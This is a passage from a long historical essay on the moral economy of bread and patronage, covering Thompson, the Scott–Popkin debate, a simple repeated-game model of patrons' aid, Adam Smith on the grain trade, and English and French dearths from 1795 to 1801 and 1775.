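Patrons usually had several of these ties at once, and losing one could mean losing others. A landowner who no longer needs labourers may move to London, where he no longer fears them or hears what his neighbours say about him. Because the ties can disappear together, it is rarely possible to isolate the effect of any one of them.

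### Rule by display in a weak state

Thompson gave his fullest answer in "The Patricians and the Plebs", a chapter of *Customs in Common* that grew out of two articles from the 1970s. He began by distrusting the word "paternalism". He compared a description of the English aristocracy with one of slave-owners in colonial Brazil. Both showed a great landowner who kept order, settled disputes and looked after his people, and with small changes either could have described the other group. He also noticed that writers always placed the kindly squire in the previous generation. A poem of 1774 mourned him as recently gone, but Thomas More had made the same kind of complaint two and a half centuries earlier.

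Direct control over labourers was weakening. Fewer workers lived in their employer's house or ate at his table, and more took money wages and changed masters when they liked. In a story that Daniel Defoe published in 1724, a magistrate tells a cloth worker that he has spoken with his master. "Not my Master," the worker replies, "I hop I am my own Master." He accepts the word "employer", and he calls the magistrate "your Worship" throughout. Thompson took the worker's deference to the magistrate, even as he rejected his employer's authority, as a clue to how the gentry ruled.

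Small favours were disappearing too. In 1707 tenants and officials of the bishop of Winchester complained about his steward, Heron, who had stopped paying the five shillings a manor jury spent drinking the bishop's health and the six or seven shillings for shoeing the officers' horses. Heron answered that people came to insist on such favours as rights, "& then your Lordship is not thanked for them". Custom protects the poor by turning a gift into something they can claim, but a patron gets little thanks for paying what everyone thinks he owes, so he has less reason to keep paying.

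Central government could not make up for this loss of control. Ministers used public offices largely to reward supporters. The army was small for work at home and badly overstretched in the riots of 1766, and officers who acted against civilians risked being taken to court. The landowners had deliberately kept the Crown limited since the revolution of 1688, because a king with a strong bureaucracy and a large army might have turned on them. In Thompson's view, they had to accept "the licence of the crowd" in return for a limited monarchy and a weak state. He accepted that the same state was formidable abroad and efficient at collecting taxes, but it was weak at coercing its own population quickly.

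Thompson argued that the gentry filled the gap with display. He compared their public life to theatre, citing their wigs and canes, the hunt, the procession of the judges and their late entry into church. Charity was part of the show, and more often took the form of a roasted ox, a prize for a race or a generous donation in a dearth than of steady daily care. A writer in the *London Magazine* in 1738 recommended small prizes for the girls who danced best at village festivals, so that they would return to work with "grateful Obedience to their Superiors". Thompson thought such gestures earned the gentry deference far out of proportion to the money they spent.

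The rich could also stage mercy. In 1728 the duke of Montagu wanted to save his servant John Potter, who had been condemned to death for stealing the duke's hangings. He arranged for Potter's name to go into the death warrant together with a reprieve, which Potter would not learn of until the morning of the execution. Three days later the duke wrote again, anxious that the reprieve might arrive late, because the ladies of his family kept pressing him about it. The plan was calculated, but the ladies, at least, apparently felt some pity for Potter.

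The gentry could look generous partly because other people stood between them and the poor. Farmers paid the labourers, and parish overseers refused relief. Millers and dealers took the blame for the price of bread, although high corn prices also helped farmers pay their rents to landowners. A landowner could therefore appear to mediate a quarrel from which he profited. In 1792 a Quaker merchant said that a magistrate dealing with the sailors then rioting at North Shields should speak firmly first, and then "put on the Man of feeling and Humanity" and promise to lay their grievances before Parliament.

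Restoring authority took more than force. When crowds attacked turnpikes in Yorkshire in 1753, the prime minister, Henry Pelham, wrote that the trouble would return once the troops had left unless the rioters saw that the leading men of the county were against them. In Somerset that same summer, the gentry made concessions. Earl Poulett reported that some of the crowd at Taunton had begun to ask why some people should be rich and others poor. The local magistrates were afraid to act. Gentlemen went out and asked the crowd what it wanted, promised to prosecute the millers and bakers, and undertook to buy corn and sell it in small quantities. Poulett apologised to the government for troubling it with these "little disturbances".

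The poor were also performing when they showed deference. The man who touched his hat to the squire by day might poison the squire's dogs at night, and some of the poor criticized their betters in anonymous letters. In one from Henley-on-Thames, the writer told the local gentlemen that they were mistaken to call themselves gentlemen. On Thompson's account, the poor gave deference in return for cheap corn, relief and tolerance of their festivals and disturbances, so what the rich regarded as an "act of giving" was also an "act of getting" by the poor. Thompson concluded that the poor imposed some of the duties of paternalism on the rich, just as the rich imposed deference on the poor.

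Critics complained that Thompson's two-sided picture left out the middle class. He granted that it suited villages, small towns and manufacturing districts better than London. Crowds bargained successfully over bread mostly in such places, so the concession does little to weaken his argument here. The gentry's motives are a more serious problem, because much of his evidence comes from letters to ministers about how to manage disorder, and even a kind man would discuss tactics in such a letter. Thompson added in a footnote that he did not doubt the gentry had a genuine paternalist tradition, but had left it aside as a different theme. The chapter makes a strong case that the gentry needed to look after the poor in order to rule without much effort or expense, but it cannot show how many would have done so anyway.

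### Safety first

James C. Scott's *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976) examines the question from the dependants' side, mainly in colonial Vietnam and Burma. It owes little to Thompson despite the shared phrase. According to the abstract of *Moral Economy in Its Place*, Scott took his ideas from sociological theories of exchange and added Thompson's term after finishing the book.

Scott started from the risk of hunger. He used the image of a man standing up to his neck in water, whom a ripple could drown. For a household in that position, an extra sack of rice in a good year is worth much less than the sack that prevents starvation in a bad one, so it puts safety first. It may pursue a higher income if it can do so safely, but it will usually refuse a gamble that could leave it without enough to eat, even one that would raise its income on average.

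Suppose a family needs 50 baskets of rice a year, and harvests 100 baskets in four years out of five and 60 in the fifth. A fixed rent of 40 leaves the family 60 baskets in a good year but only 20 in the bad one. Another landlord takes 48 in good years and 10 in the bad year. He is slightly greedier by the usual measure, since he collects 202 baskets over the five years rather than 200, but his tenants always keep at least 50. On Scott's account, tenants would think him much fairer, because they judge a landlord by what he leaves them and when.

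From this Scott derived two moral principles. One was a right to subsistence, his version of the subsistence norm. The other was reciprocity, which obliges anyone who receives a gift or service to return something of similar value later. Between unequal people, reciprocity took the form of patronage. *Subsistence ethic as a causal factor* (2009) stresses that Scott meant this as a causal theory, in which a society's shared values help determine the form of its politics, including whether and when people rebel.

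He thought the terms depended on the balance of exchange as well as on reciprocity. The balance was a matter of what each side supplied and how well the other could manage without it. The sociologist Peter Blau had already argued that a person's dependence on someone who supplies a service is greater the more that service exceeds the next best alternative. A tenant with no other land to rent depends heavily on his landlord, who needs tenants but hardly needs any particular one. A single tenant therefore has little leverage, and most of it comes from the chance that others will leave or protest with him.

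French rule in Vietnam changed this balance. According to a 1981 review of Scott's book in The New York Review of Books, village elders before the French periodically leased communal land to families in trouble and put more of the tax burden on the better off, and landlords adjusted their rents to the size of the harvest. Under the French, much of the common land passed into private hands, and landlords used the new courts to enforce fixed rents regardless of the crop. When depression and famine came in 1930, landlords put grilles on their windows and collected their rents through agents. Peasants with sticks and amulets attacked the houses of officials, and French aircraft bombed them.

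Of the five ties, fear of disorder had most clearly weakened. A landlord backed by a colonial state had less reason to worry about what his tenants thought. Tenants still believed that landlords owed them help in a bad year, even after many of the rich had dropped that norm, and on Scott's reading the tenants' anger came from this belief.

### Popkin's reply

Samuel Popkin, another political scientist who had worked in Vietnam, attacked this account three years later in *The Rational Peasant* (1979). He thought that peasants weighed costs and benefits much as small business owners do, both in the market and in their dealings with neighbours and patrons. He wrote, as quoted by Jörg Hartmann, that peasants strive "not merely to protect but to raise their subsistence level" through public and private investments.

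Popkin's main objection was that families had little reason to trust a village insurance scheme. A family with a good harvest would have to hand over part of it to elders who might keep it, for the benefit of neighbours who might not repay. Each family would do better by holding back while the others contributed. Villages that could not agree to build shared irrigation works, he argued, were unlikely to have run generous welfare schemes. Families put their savings into children and animals, which they could watch. Even if everyone is honest, neighbours tend to need help in the same year, when none of them can give it, because drought and flood strike a whole district at once.

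According to Popkin, villages commonly dealt with destitute people by declaring them "nonvillagers" and driving them out. The notables used communal land to enrich themselves. Rich patrons helped particular clients, but they preferred to deal with each one separately so that the clients would not bargain together. A loan in a bad year earned a client's gratitude and helped keep the villagers from uniting.

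The peasants he described were also quicker than Scott's to use new opportunities. The abler ones allied with colonial officials and turned the new institutions to their own advantage. He denied that rebels wanted to restore an older order and attributed rebellion to organisation. Catholic priests, leaders of new sects and later the Communists offered peasants practical benefits and enough leadership to make joint action worthwhile.

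The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Scott never claimed that the old villages were equal, and he said that the protection they gave varied in strength from one village to the next. Another passage that Hartmann quotes describes moral economists as assuming that the older institutions led calculating people to treat peasants better, not as believing that people had once been kinder. So both sides could agree that landlords calculated, but they disagreed about whether a shared belief in the right to subsistence changed the result.

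### What evidence would separate them

One way to test why patrons gave aid is to look at who received it. If aid followed need, records should show it reaching widows without sons, disabled people and the very old. If patrons gave aid in return for services, it should have gone mostly to families with able workers or useful connections, and the expelled "nonvillagers" should turn out to be those with least to offer. Good household records from before French rule would do much to settle the question, but the surviving information about those villages is sparse and unreliable. Both writers drew on the French geographer Pierre Gourou and formed opposite impressions from his work.

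The timing of changes would also help distinguish the two theories. Both predict that terms get worse for tenants when land becomes scarce or landlords can call on police. If Popkin is right, terms should worsen about as fast as bargaining power shifts. If norms have some independent effect, landlords should be slower to change terms, especially if they grew up under the old ones, and should pause when tenants begin to go hungry.

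Rebellions offer a third test. Suppose two districts pay the same amount on average, one as a fixed charge and the other as a share of the crop. Scott would expect more anger under the fixed charge, concentrated in years of bad harvests. Popkin would expect revolt wherever someone could organise it. The risings of 1930 do not show whose prediction is right, because fixed taxes, a slump, hunger and active organisers were all present at once.

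One small piece of evidence favours Scott. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that, according to Scott's documents, Vietnamese peasants who seized food sometimes kept what they needed to live on and gave the rest back to the notables. The lace-workers of Honiton had similarly returned the farmers' money and empty sacks. Popkin could answer that restraint lowers the risk of punishment, and it probably did, but people who simply took what they could get would not have stopped at subsistence. The reviewer found Scott's approach more convincing than Popkin's but judged the Vietnamese evidence decisive for neither. That seems fair, though Popkin was right to ask how Scott knew what peasants thought moral, and right that an ethic alone does not ensure a supply of food.

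The rich may also have helped the poor to preserve the system they lived off. In Michael Watts's view, Hausa rulers protected peasants for this reason. No single peasant had to be worth saving, since the rulers lived off the peasantry as a whole. English evidence points the same way. Thompson cites John Walter and Keith Wrightson's argument that seventeenth-century authorities could come out of a dearth stronger if people saw them exert themselves. The authorities proclaimed fast days and pursued grain hoarders, along with drunkards and people who swore.

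But an interest shared by all the rich does not automatically lead any one of them to act. Each landowner would prefer his neighbours to pay for the district's peace. In his letter of 1753, Pelham was trying to persuade the few gentlemen he had met to be more active. Reputation may have mattered mainly because it helped to overcome this reluctance. A landowner's equals thought badly of him if he left the subscription to others, which gave him a private reason to serve the interest of his class.

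### The bargain as a repeated game

In *Solidarity Networks in Preindustrial Societies: Rational Peasants with a Moral Economy*, the economist Fafchamps observed that Scott had not explained how mutual insurance survives when people have reasons to cheat. One way to reconcile rational self-interest with a moral economy is to treat the relation between patron and client as an implicit contract, an unwritten exchange that continues because both sides expect to gain from it. The patron gives aid in a bad year because he would otherwise lose the client's services in later years.

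The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. In a bad year aid would cost the patron an amount c. He gives it if

c ≤ m + r + [d/(1−d)]v

Here m is the value he places on acting on his conscience, r is the loss from disorder that he expects to avoid, and v is the yearly net value of keeping the client. The weight he puts on next year compared with this one is d, which is between 0 and 1. A benefit of v next year is worth dv to him today, the same benefit a year later is worth d²v, and so on. These values add up to [d/(1−d)]v.

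| | v | d | m + r | Right-hand side | Does he give aid costing 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable client | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 18 | Yes |
| Client he needs less | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 4.5 | No |
| The same client, with some fear or conscience | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10 | Just |
| Valuable client, less patient patron | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 | No |

In the first row, a patron with no conscience and nothing to fear still gives aid, because the client's future services are worth 18 to him and the aid costs 10. When the client's yearly value falls to 0.5, those services are worth only 4.5, and aid stops unless conscience and fear together make up the difference of 5.5. In the last row, the client is as useful as in the first, but the patron cares less about the future, perhaps because he plans to sell the estate.

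The value of a client to the patron, v, includes labour, military service and political support. It also includes the patron's good name, if refusing aid would damage it for years. Because v is net of what the patron expects to spend on the client later, it falls by a larger proportion than the client's contribution does. Suppose a client brings in 3 a year and needs aid costing 10 in one year out of ten, or 1 a year on average, so that the net value is 2. If the client's work loses half its worth, he brings in 1.5 and the net value drops to 0.5, a fall of three quarters. A moderate decline in the usefulness of labour can therefore end the arrangement.

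v counts only what the patron would actually lose by refusing. If a hungry client has nowhere else to go, the patron may refuse aid and still keep most of the client's labour. A hard-working tenant with no alternative can therefore be very valuable and have almost no leverage, which is Blau's point again. Likewise, r cannot exceed the price of protection. A riot might cost the patron 8, but if guards costing 3 would prevent it, fear adds only 3. With v at 0.5, the right-hand side comes to 7.5, and he hires the guards. Eighteenth-century English magistrates could rarely buy protection so cheaply.

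The condition identifies when a patron would be willing to help, but not how much help he owes or what counts as refusing. Many different bargains could satisfy both sides, including stingy ones. If clients expect nothing and will keep working regardless, even a patron who could afford to be generous has no selfish reason to be. Custom can settle these questions by establishing what a decent landlord does in a bad year and when his tenants may fairly abandon him. So Scott's ethic can matter a good deal even if patrons and clients bargain as Popkin describes, and a patron may stop helping because expectations have changed, though he needs the client as much as before.

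Some later cases, such as the American South after planters had machines to pick their cotton, are close to an experiment in lowering v. But aid can survive even when v falls to zero, if c also falls. Since c measures what the patron feels he gives up, it may be small for a much richer patron, who may hardly notice a sum that once hurt. When v is 0.5, a patron with neither fear nor conscience still gives aid with a c of 4. If v is zero, he needs only a very weak conscience to give aid when c is close to zero.

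James Woodforde, a Norfolk clergyman who kept a diary of his meals, was in roughly this position. In March 1795, while the poor of his parish were receiving subsidised brown bread, he ate boiled chicken and a pig's face, pea soup, a rump of beef, a very large roast turkey, macaroni and a batter custard pudding. Thompson quotes the menu with some disgust. A man who dined like that could have paid towards his parishioners' bread without eating any less well. But the parishioners in such a case depend entirely on m, because they have nothing to withhold from the patron if his conscience fails.

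## How free trade in grain displaced the old duties

Woodforde's poorer parishioners had to hope that he and his neighbours would feel obliged to help them. Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher and economist, thought that hungry people could rely more on the corn dealer's wish to make money. If he was right, a magistrate who held down prices in a dearth was doing harm, and a landowner could refuse to do the same without feeling guilty. By 1801 the British Home Secretary was making much the same argument in his letters.

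### Smith's case for the corn dealer

Political economy favoured free internal trade in grain. Its best-known work, Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), makes the argument in a few pages of Book IV. Smith started from the fact that a country has to live on one harvest until the next. Imports added little, since by an estimate he cited they made up no more than one part in 570 of the grain Britain consumed. If the crop is a quarter short and people go on eating at the usual rate, the grain will run out after 39 weeks, 13 weeks before the next harvest. They have to start eating less in the autumn, when there still seems to be plenty, and Smith thought that a high price would make them do it.

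Smith also thought dealers would tend to find the right price without meaning to. A dealer who charges too much in the winter still has grain left in the summer, when some of it has spoiled and the new crop is about to bring the price down. A dealer who charges too little sells out early and misses the higher prices later. A dealer makes the most money if his stock just lasts the year, which is also what his customers need. Smith compared the dealer to a ship's captain who puts the crew on short rations when provisions run low. If the captain is too cautious, the crew go a little hungry for no reason, but if he is too generous, they may starve before they reach port.

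Most people suspected that dealers conspired to raise prices, a fear Smith compared to the fear of witches. He argued that no trade was harder to monopolise. The crop was worth far more than a few rich men could afford, and it began the year divided among farmers all over the country, who could not meet to fix a price. Any dealer with too much grain would cut his price before his rivals did. Smith thought that even a dealer who bought grain to resell soon afterwards in the same market did no lasting harm. Such a dealer lost money if he misjudged the price, and otherwise made people economise slightly sooner, so that they suffered less later.

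Dealers also moved grain from place to place. A wet summer that ruins the crop on low ground may suit the dry uplands, so some districts usually have grain to spare in a bad year, and dealers can profit by carrying it to where it is scarcest. Smith argued that in a large corn-growing country with free trade between its parts, even the worst season could not cause a famine. Dealers would also increase future harvests. A farmer who had to sell his own corn a little at a time kept much of his money tied up in unsold grain, but if he could sell the whole crop to a merchant, he could spend the money on cattle and labourers.

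Adam Smith argued that if a government limited the price of grain during a dearth, either farmers would keep their grain from market and people might starve at the beginning of the season, or farmers would sell it at the low price and people would eat it too fast. He believed that such attempts to remedy dearths had caused every European famine of the previous two centuries.

He made an exception for exporters, who might profit by carrying grain out of a country in dearth to a neighbour in famine. He thought a Swiss canton might sometimes have to stop exports, but a country as large as England hardly ever would. He also attacked the duties on foreign grain and the government bounties on exports, because he thought their purpose was to keep corn expensive. English landowners benefited from both, so on these points he was arguing against their interests.

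### What became of the dealer's duty

A pamphlet of 1768 called a farmer's attendance at market "a material part of his duty". It said that a farmer who claimed the right to do as he liked with his own corn was claiming "the liberty of a savage" and did not deserve society's protection. In Smith's account, the farmer has no such duty and the public gains from his freedom to sell to whom and when he likes.

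Thompson called this a "de-moralizing" of the theory of trade, and wrote in *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century* that the new political economy was "disinfested of intrusive moral imperatives". The old pamphleteers had asked what a farmer, miller or magistrate ought to do in a dearth, while the economists asked what would happen to supply and price. Thompson thought the economists kept their moral remarks for the beginning and end of their works. He did not mean that Smith was a bad man or indifferent to the public good.

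Taken literally, this is an overstatement. In his argument, Smith calls the laws that forced farmers to act as retailers "evident violations of natural liberty, and therefore unjust". A. W. Coats, a historian of economics, objected in 1972 that Smith's economics rested on a moral philosophy, and Thompson later conceded that he might have made the point clearer. Thompson quoted with approval the legal historian P. S. Atiyah, who thought that economists had adopted "a particular type of morality in the interests of a particular type of economy" more than they had separated morality from economics.

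Istvan Hont and Michael Ignatieff replied more thoroughly in a 1983 essay on needs and justice in *The Wealth of Nations*. In the passages that Thompson quotes, they complained that his contrast between moral economy and political economy caricatured both. Both sides wanted the poor to have enough to eat, but they disagreed about how to achieve it. The economists also disagreed among themselves. Sir James Steuart, whose work on political economy came before Smith's, wanted public granaries that would sell grain when it was scarce. The French philosopher Denis Diderot called it a "cannibal principle" to put property above need in a famine. On Hont and Ignatieff's reading, Smith was trying to show that free markets in food and labour could balance in a way that respected both property and humanity. Farmers would grow more grain and the poor would have work to pay for it, so they would not need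 a right to other people's grain.

Hont and Ignatieff disagreed with Thompson about whether Smith meant his case for free trade in grain to apply during famines. Smith wrote that a government could be pardoned for overriding a farmer's freedom to sell only "in cases of the most urgent necessity". Hont and Ignatieff concluded from this that he had not meant to include actual famines. Thompson thought they were reading too much into one short clause. The text mostly supports Thompson. The clause comes in a discussion of export bans, and Smith says nothing similar about price limits at home. Earlier in the same chapter, he calls complete freedom of the corn trade the only effective way to prevent a famine. *Adam Smith on Justice and the Needs of the Poor* (2012) also rejects the view that Smith believed in a natural right to subsistence or accepted a "right of necessity", the old doctrine that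 a starving person may take what he needs.

Hont and Ignatieff seem to be right that Smith wanted the poor to eat. But Thompson also seems to be right that Smith undid the older obligation, because under his system no particular farmer or landowner owed the poor anything when bread was expensive. This would matter little to a labourer if wages and harvests rose as Smith expected. In a year when they did not, he could still ask the parish for poor relief, but he no longer had a recognised complaint against a farmer with a full barn.

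### The law from 1772 to 1844

Parliament debated the corn trade from 1767 and in 1772 repealed the main statutes against forestalling, regrating and engrossing, four years before Smith's *Wealth of Nations* appeared. Edmund Burke, the Irish-born politician and writer, was a leading supporter of repeal. The Act was poorly drafted. Smith noticed that it left in force a 1663 law prohibiting dealers from reselling grain in the same market within three months. It also left the common law, built up by judges from past cases, unchanged, and in 1780 a standard handbook for magistrates still included a warning that the old trading offences survived there.

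During the dearth of 1795, Lord Kenyon, the chief justice, told a grand jury in Shropshire that Parliament had repealed the Tudor Act, "whether wisely or unwisely", but that forestalling was still an offence at common law, as old as the constitution. Thompson's 1971 essay suggests that prosecutions in 1795 and 1800–1 probably reached their highest level for a quarter of a century. Most of the defendants were small traders, as before, but two were larger dealers. In July 1800, at a trial before Kenyon, a jury convicted a corn factor named Rusby of regrating oats. A few weeks later the Worcester assizes convicted a merchant named Waddington of forestalling hops.

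Waddington appealed, but the court upheld his conviction. According to the judgment quoted in *Another Georgian Ruling On The English Law Of Hops*, a post on a beer-history blog, most of the evidence concerned "forehand bargains", in which he had agreed with planters to buy hops that were still growing. Kenyon, the most senior criminal judge in England, thought this evidence was sufficient for the jury. He was prepared to treat these bargains as a crime, although Smith had described a similar practice, in which dealers contracted with farmers years ahead, as a normal and useful part of the corn trade.

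Kenyon's reasons were partly political. In 1800 he said that the offence was essential to the country's existence, a remark Thompson quotes from a study by the historian Douglas Hay that appeared as *The State and the Market* (1999). When people knew there was a law to turn to, Kenyon said, "it composed their minds", and they were less likely to rise up. Magistrates had always revived the old law in bad years for the same reason. The common-law offences lasted until 1844, more than seventy years after Parliament had apparently settled the matter.

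### Burke and the duke of Portland

Burke addressed his *Thoughts and Details on Scarcity* to the prime minister, William Pitt, in November 1795, and it was published in 1800. He admired the "general equity" with which buyers and sellers settled each other's wants, and thought that government would ruin this as soon as it entered the market. He called the laws of commerce "the laws of nature, and consequently the laws of God". He disliked the phrase "the labouring poor", and wrote that people should show compassion in action but not lament the condition of labourers. He thought they should recommend patience, work, sobriety, frugality and religion to labourers, and called all the rest "downright fraud".

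Burke therefore did not oppose charity, but he denied that the poor could claim it. Thompson thought the pamphlet combined hysterical fear of revolution with the new economics, and probably helped to harden government policy in 1800. *Before political economy*, a study of the English debate over grain in 1794–96, rejects much of this. It argues that no doctrinaire political economy yet existed, and that people reasoned about scarcity from particular circumstances and past experience. On this account, Burke came late to the debate, drew on legal ideas, ignored most of what others were saying and had little success.

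This is a fair warning against treating the whole political class of 1795 as followers of Smith. The Berkshire magistrates who met at Speenhamland that May drew up a scale of relief for working families based on household size, which does not suggest they expected the market to provide for everyone. But a few converts in the right offices could matter a good deal. According to Thompson, Pitt and his colleague Lord Grenville had read Smith on the corn trade together in the 1780s and been convinced. When Pitt wavered in 1800, Grenville reminded him of what they had believed.

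The duke of Portland, Pitt's Home Secretary, applied the doctrine to magistrates. In September 1800 some people in Oxford brought hampers of butter into the market, sold it at a shilling a pound and gave the money to the owner. Cavalry then arrived at the request of the university's vice-chancellor. The mayor and magistrates were surprised to see soldiers, and the town clerk wrote to London on their behalf that there had been no disorder apart from the butter. He added that the magistrates were busy suppressing forestalling, which they considered one of the main causes of high prices.

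Portland's reply, dated the next day, called the sale of the butter "a violent and unjustifiable attack on property" and took it for granted that the magistrates would have arrested those responsible. In a private letter a few days later he called them a "foolish Corporation". In October he told the vice-chancellor that the so-called engrossers were really the "purveyors and provident Stewards of the Public", an idea very close to Smith's comparison with a ship's captain. Only two or three months earlier, the courts had convicted Rusby and Waddington for dealings of this kind, so an Oxford magistrate who wanted to do his duty could not easily follow both the chief justice and the Home Secretary.

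In April 1801 Portland went further and wrote to Earl Mount Edgcumbe to object to an agreement by Cornish farmers to supply the markets at reduced prices. He had heard that the county authorities had put pressure on the farmers, but he also objected to the agreement itself, because he thought it would discourage investment in farming and so worsen the distress. He discouraged generous subscriptions for cheap corn too, because they used up stocks. Thompson thought that Portland was enforcing Smith's views strictly, not distorting them. Portland's basic reasoning did follow Smith's, since cheap corn, whatever the cause, encourages people to consume it faster. But Smith had written against government orders to sell at a fixed price, and had not said that farmers were wrong to choose to charge their neighbours less.

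### Force and doctrine

Thompson gave two reasons why the old bargain between crowd and magistrate broke down between 1795 and 1801. The first was force. Britain had been at war with revolutionary France since 1793, and fear of invasion led the government to raise the Volunteers, part-time companies of armed local men. A magistrate who had once waited two or three days for soldiers could now call on armed neighbours. The war also made the gentry afraid of revolution, so many of them saw sedition in price-setting that their fathers would have tolerated. The second reason was the gentry's belief in political economy, which led them to see repression as in the public interest.

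The doctrine of free trade in grain had changed little by itself by 1795. Parliament had accepted free internal trade in 1772, and Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* had been in print for nearly twenty years, but magistrates still bargained. Smith had not expected the doctrine to stop them. He compared laws about corn to laws about religion, and wrote that because people cared so much about both, "government must yield to their prejudices" to keep the peace. In 1776 this accurately described how English magistrates behaved.

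Force had limits. Soldiers had to buy bread too, and in 1795 some joined price-setting riots. The duke of Richmond explained that country people were getting relief from their parishes and from subscriptions, while the soldiers got none. The authorities executed several militiamen for taking part. Local magistrates who had to live with the consequences of using troops did not necessarily use them, even when they were nearby. At Oxford in 1800 the magistrates did not want the cavalry that was already in the town, and at Exeter in 1801 the farmers still came to terms with the crowd.

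The two causes seem to have worked on different people. The Volunteers made it safe to refuse the crowd, and doctrine gave ministers in London a reason to insist that reluctant magistrates do so. Both changed the patron's calculation described in the previous section. Cheap protection gave him less to fear, and Smith's argument that cheap corn would hurt the people it was supposed to help eased his conscience. Doctrine could also protect his reputation, since a gentleman who stayed out of a subscription on Portland's advice no longer looked mean to his neighbours.

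Power probably did more than Smith's doctrine to displace the old duties. Smith's ideas were available for two decades before they had much effect on how magistrates treated crowds, and that effect began once the gentry were armed and frightened. Fear of revolution would probably have led to harsher treatment even if nobody had read Smith. But the letter to Cornwall is hard to explain without the doctrine, because there was no riot to suppress there and the farmers had apparently agreed to the lower price.

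Landowners also had money at stake. The agricultural historian G. E. Mingay estimated that in the areas he studied, rents rose by 40 to 50 per cent between 1750 and 1790 and by another 80 to 90 per cent by 1815. These figures imply that rents in 1815 were about 2.5 to 2.9 times their 1750 level, though wartime inflation accounts for some of the rise. High corn prices helped tenants to pay. Parliament also adopted Smith's ideas selectively. It freed the inland trade in 1772 and eased imports somewhat in 1773, but kept laws restricting foreign grain until 1846. This delay suggests that cheap bread was not the only concern of a Parliament of landowners.

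### Whether the market fed people

Arthur Young's figures for 1796 show a wheat crop less than a quarter short and a price 81 per cent higher. Smith's argument can account for these figures, which are sometimes read as proof of profiteering. People are so reluctant to eat less bread that it takes a large rise in price to make them eat a little less. Charles Davenant had estimated in 1699 that a harvest one-tenth short raised the price by three-tenths.

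Small farmers made the effect stronger because they kept back grain for seed and for their own families, as the economic historian J. D. Gould pointed out. Suppose that farmers normally harvest 100 bushels, keep 40 and sell 60. If the harvest falls to 75 and they still keep 40, they have only 35 to sell. A 25 per cent fall in the crop therefore reduces the amount reaching the market by 42 per cent.

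Farmers who sold three-quarters of the usual quantity at 1.81 times the usual price would have taken in about 36 per cent more money than in a normal year. Young put the gain to agriculture at £20 million. Thompson suspected that farmers also helped to push the price up. Country banks now lent to them, so even small farmers could pay the rent while holding back their corn, and farmers had learned to talk gloomily about mildew and floods every autumn. Crowds often rioted in September or October because prices had failed to fall after what looked like a good harvest. Thompson judged Smith's model "empirically unproven", but could say only that there was "some evidence on the other side".

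Some later evidence supports Smith's account. *Before political economy* cites work on farm accounts by Liam Brunt and Edmund Cannon, who found that farmers threshed about 29 per cent of their wheat in the three months before the next harvest. Those months are a quarter of the year, so farmers were evidently holding back enough to supply the summer, much as Smith described. But the reserve could run out. In normal years Warwickshire had a month or two of old grain left when the new crop came in, but the harvest of 1800 was so bad that people there had to eat the new grain as soon as it was threshed.

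It is hard to tell how much the freeing of trade contributed. *Before political economy* notes that England, unlike France, had never had formal barriers to moving grain out of a district, and that most places apart from London still ate mainly local wheat. The laws that Parliament repealed in 1772 had seldom affected large dealers, so the repeal probably changed trade little. Burial records show no mortality crisis in 1795, although the harvest was very poor. The inland trade may deserve some of the credit, as may the poor law, private charity and foreign grain, without which, Thompson thought, the country might have faced real famine in these years.

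Smith's comparison with a ship's captain is the weak point in his argument. A captain who puts his crew on short rations gives each man a smaller share, but a high price lets the rich eat as before. Smith admitted that it imposed thrift "particularly" on "the inferior ranks of people". If the country has to eat a quarter less wheat and the better-off half of the population eats as much as usual, the other half has to halve its consumption. A high price could price people already on the edge of subsistence out of the market altogether.

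The government once tried to share the shortage more evenly. In December 1800 it banned millers from making anything but wholemeal flour, so that the same wheat would produce more bread for everybody. The poor, whom the ban was meant to protect, hated it. Labourers complained that the bread gave them stomach trouble and left them too weak to work, and at Horsham in Sussex a group of women cut up a miller's sifting cloth. Parliament repealed the ban in less than two months.

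In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), which Thompson used against Smith, the economist Amartya Sen put the difficulty with price in general terms. He argued that one should ask how people get food as well as how much there is. They may grow it, receive it from an employer or the state, or buy it with wages. Sen called these their entitlements. In most of the twentieth-century famines he studied, a fall in the food supply alone could not explain why people starved. Some groups had lost their entitlements while others nearby continued to eat.

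A bad harvest can reverse Smith's best mechanism, the movement of grain to where it is scarce, because it also throws people out of work. Families who spend everything on bread stop buying shoes and cloth. In Bengal in 1873, weavers, metal workers, carpenters and fishermen went hungry before the field labourers did. If a weaving town loses both its crop and its cloth trade, its people may be able to pay only 60 shillings for a quarter of wheat, while a town with plenty of work will pay 70. If carriage costs 5 shillings, a dealer makes 5 shillings more on each quarter by taking grain out of the hungry town than by selling it there. He is responding to prices as Smith said he would, but prices depend on what people can pay, and the hungriest people have the least money. Sen noted that grain left Ireland in this way during the famine of the 1840s.

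Ireland is also evidence against Smith's claim that only government interference causes famine, but British officials in India went on quoting him. In 1812 the judge at Kaira, in western India, asked permission to import grain and sell it to retailers for little more than it cost. The governor's council refused, citing Smith on the freedom of the inland dealer. Later administrators paid small wages for labour on public works and left the price of grain to the market.

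Under Sen's argument, a government can also help the hungry without limiting prices, by giving them money to buy food in a free market. This works as long as there is enough grain and the payments keep up with the price. The English poor law did something like this. A farmer and corn merchant at Whittlesford in Cambridgeshire recorded one such arrangement in his diary in 1802. He had bought 320 quarters of rye a year earlier at 50 shillings a quarter, and the market price had since risen to 122 shillings. The poor paid 2s. 6d. a peck for their flour, and the parish paid him another 1s. 9d. to make up the difference. He called it "a Blessing to the Poor and good to me". At those prices his profit was about £1,150.

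The poor in this case bought rye flour at about three-fifths of its full price. Ratepayers covered the rest, so the dealer kept everything Smith thought a dealer was entitled to. Under the older system, a crowd or a magistrate might have made the dealer sell for less and bear some of the loss himself. The obligation to keep people fed had passed from the grain's owner to the whole parish.

### Turgot's experiment in France

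France provides a sharper test because the government changed the rules suddenly. The French police had long controlled the grain trade. They could stop grain from leaving a district with a bad harvest, search for hoards and force a merchant to lower his price. People expected the king to see that they had bread, and called him the first baker of the kingdom. Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, the finance minister, admired the economists who wanted the government to leave trade alone. On 13 September 1774 he abolished the controls on the grain trade within France.

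The harvest that year was poor. By the spring of 1775 stocks were low, the new crop was months away and the price of bread had risen sharply. In April and May crowds stopped grain boats, broke into bakeries and sold grain at what they considered a just price, much as English crowds did. The historian Cynthia Bouton counted 313 incidents in the Flour War. The crowds reached Versailles on 2 May and looted bakeries in Paris the next day.

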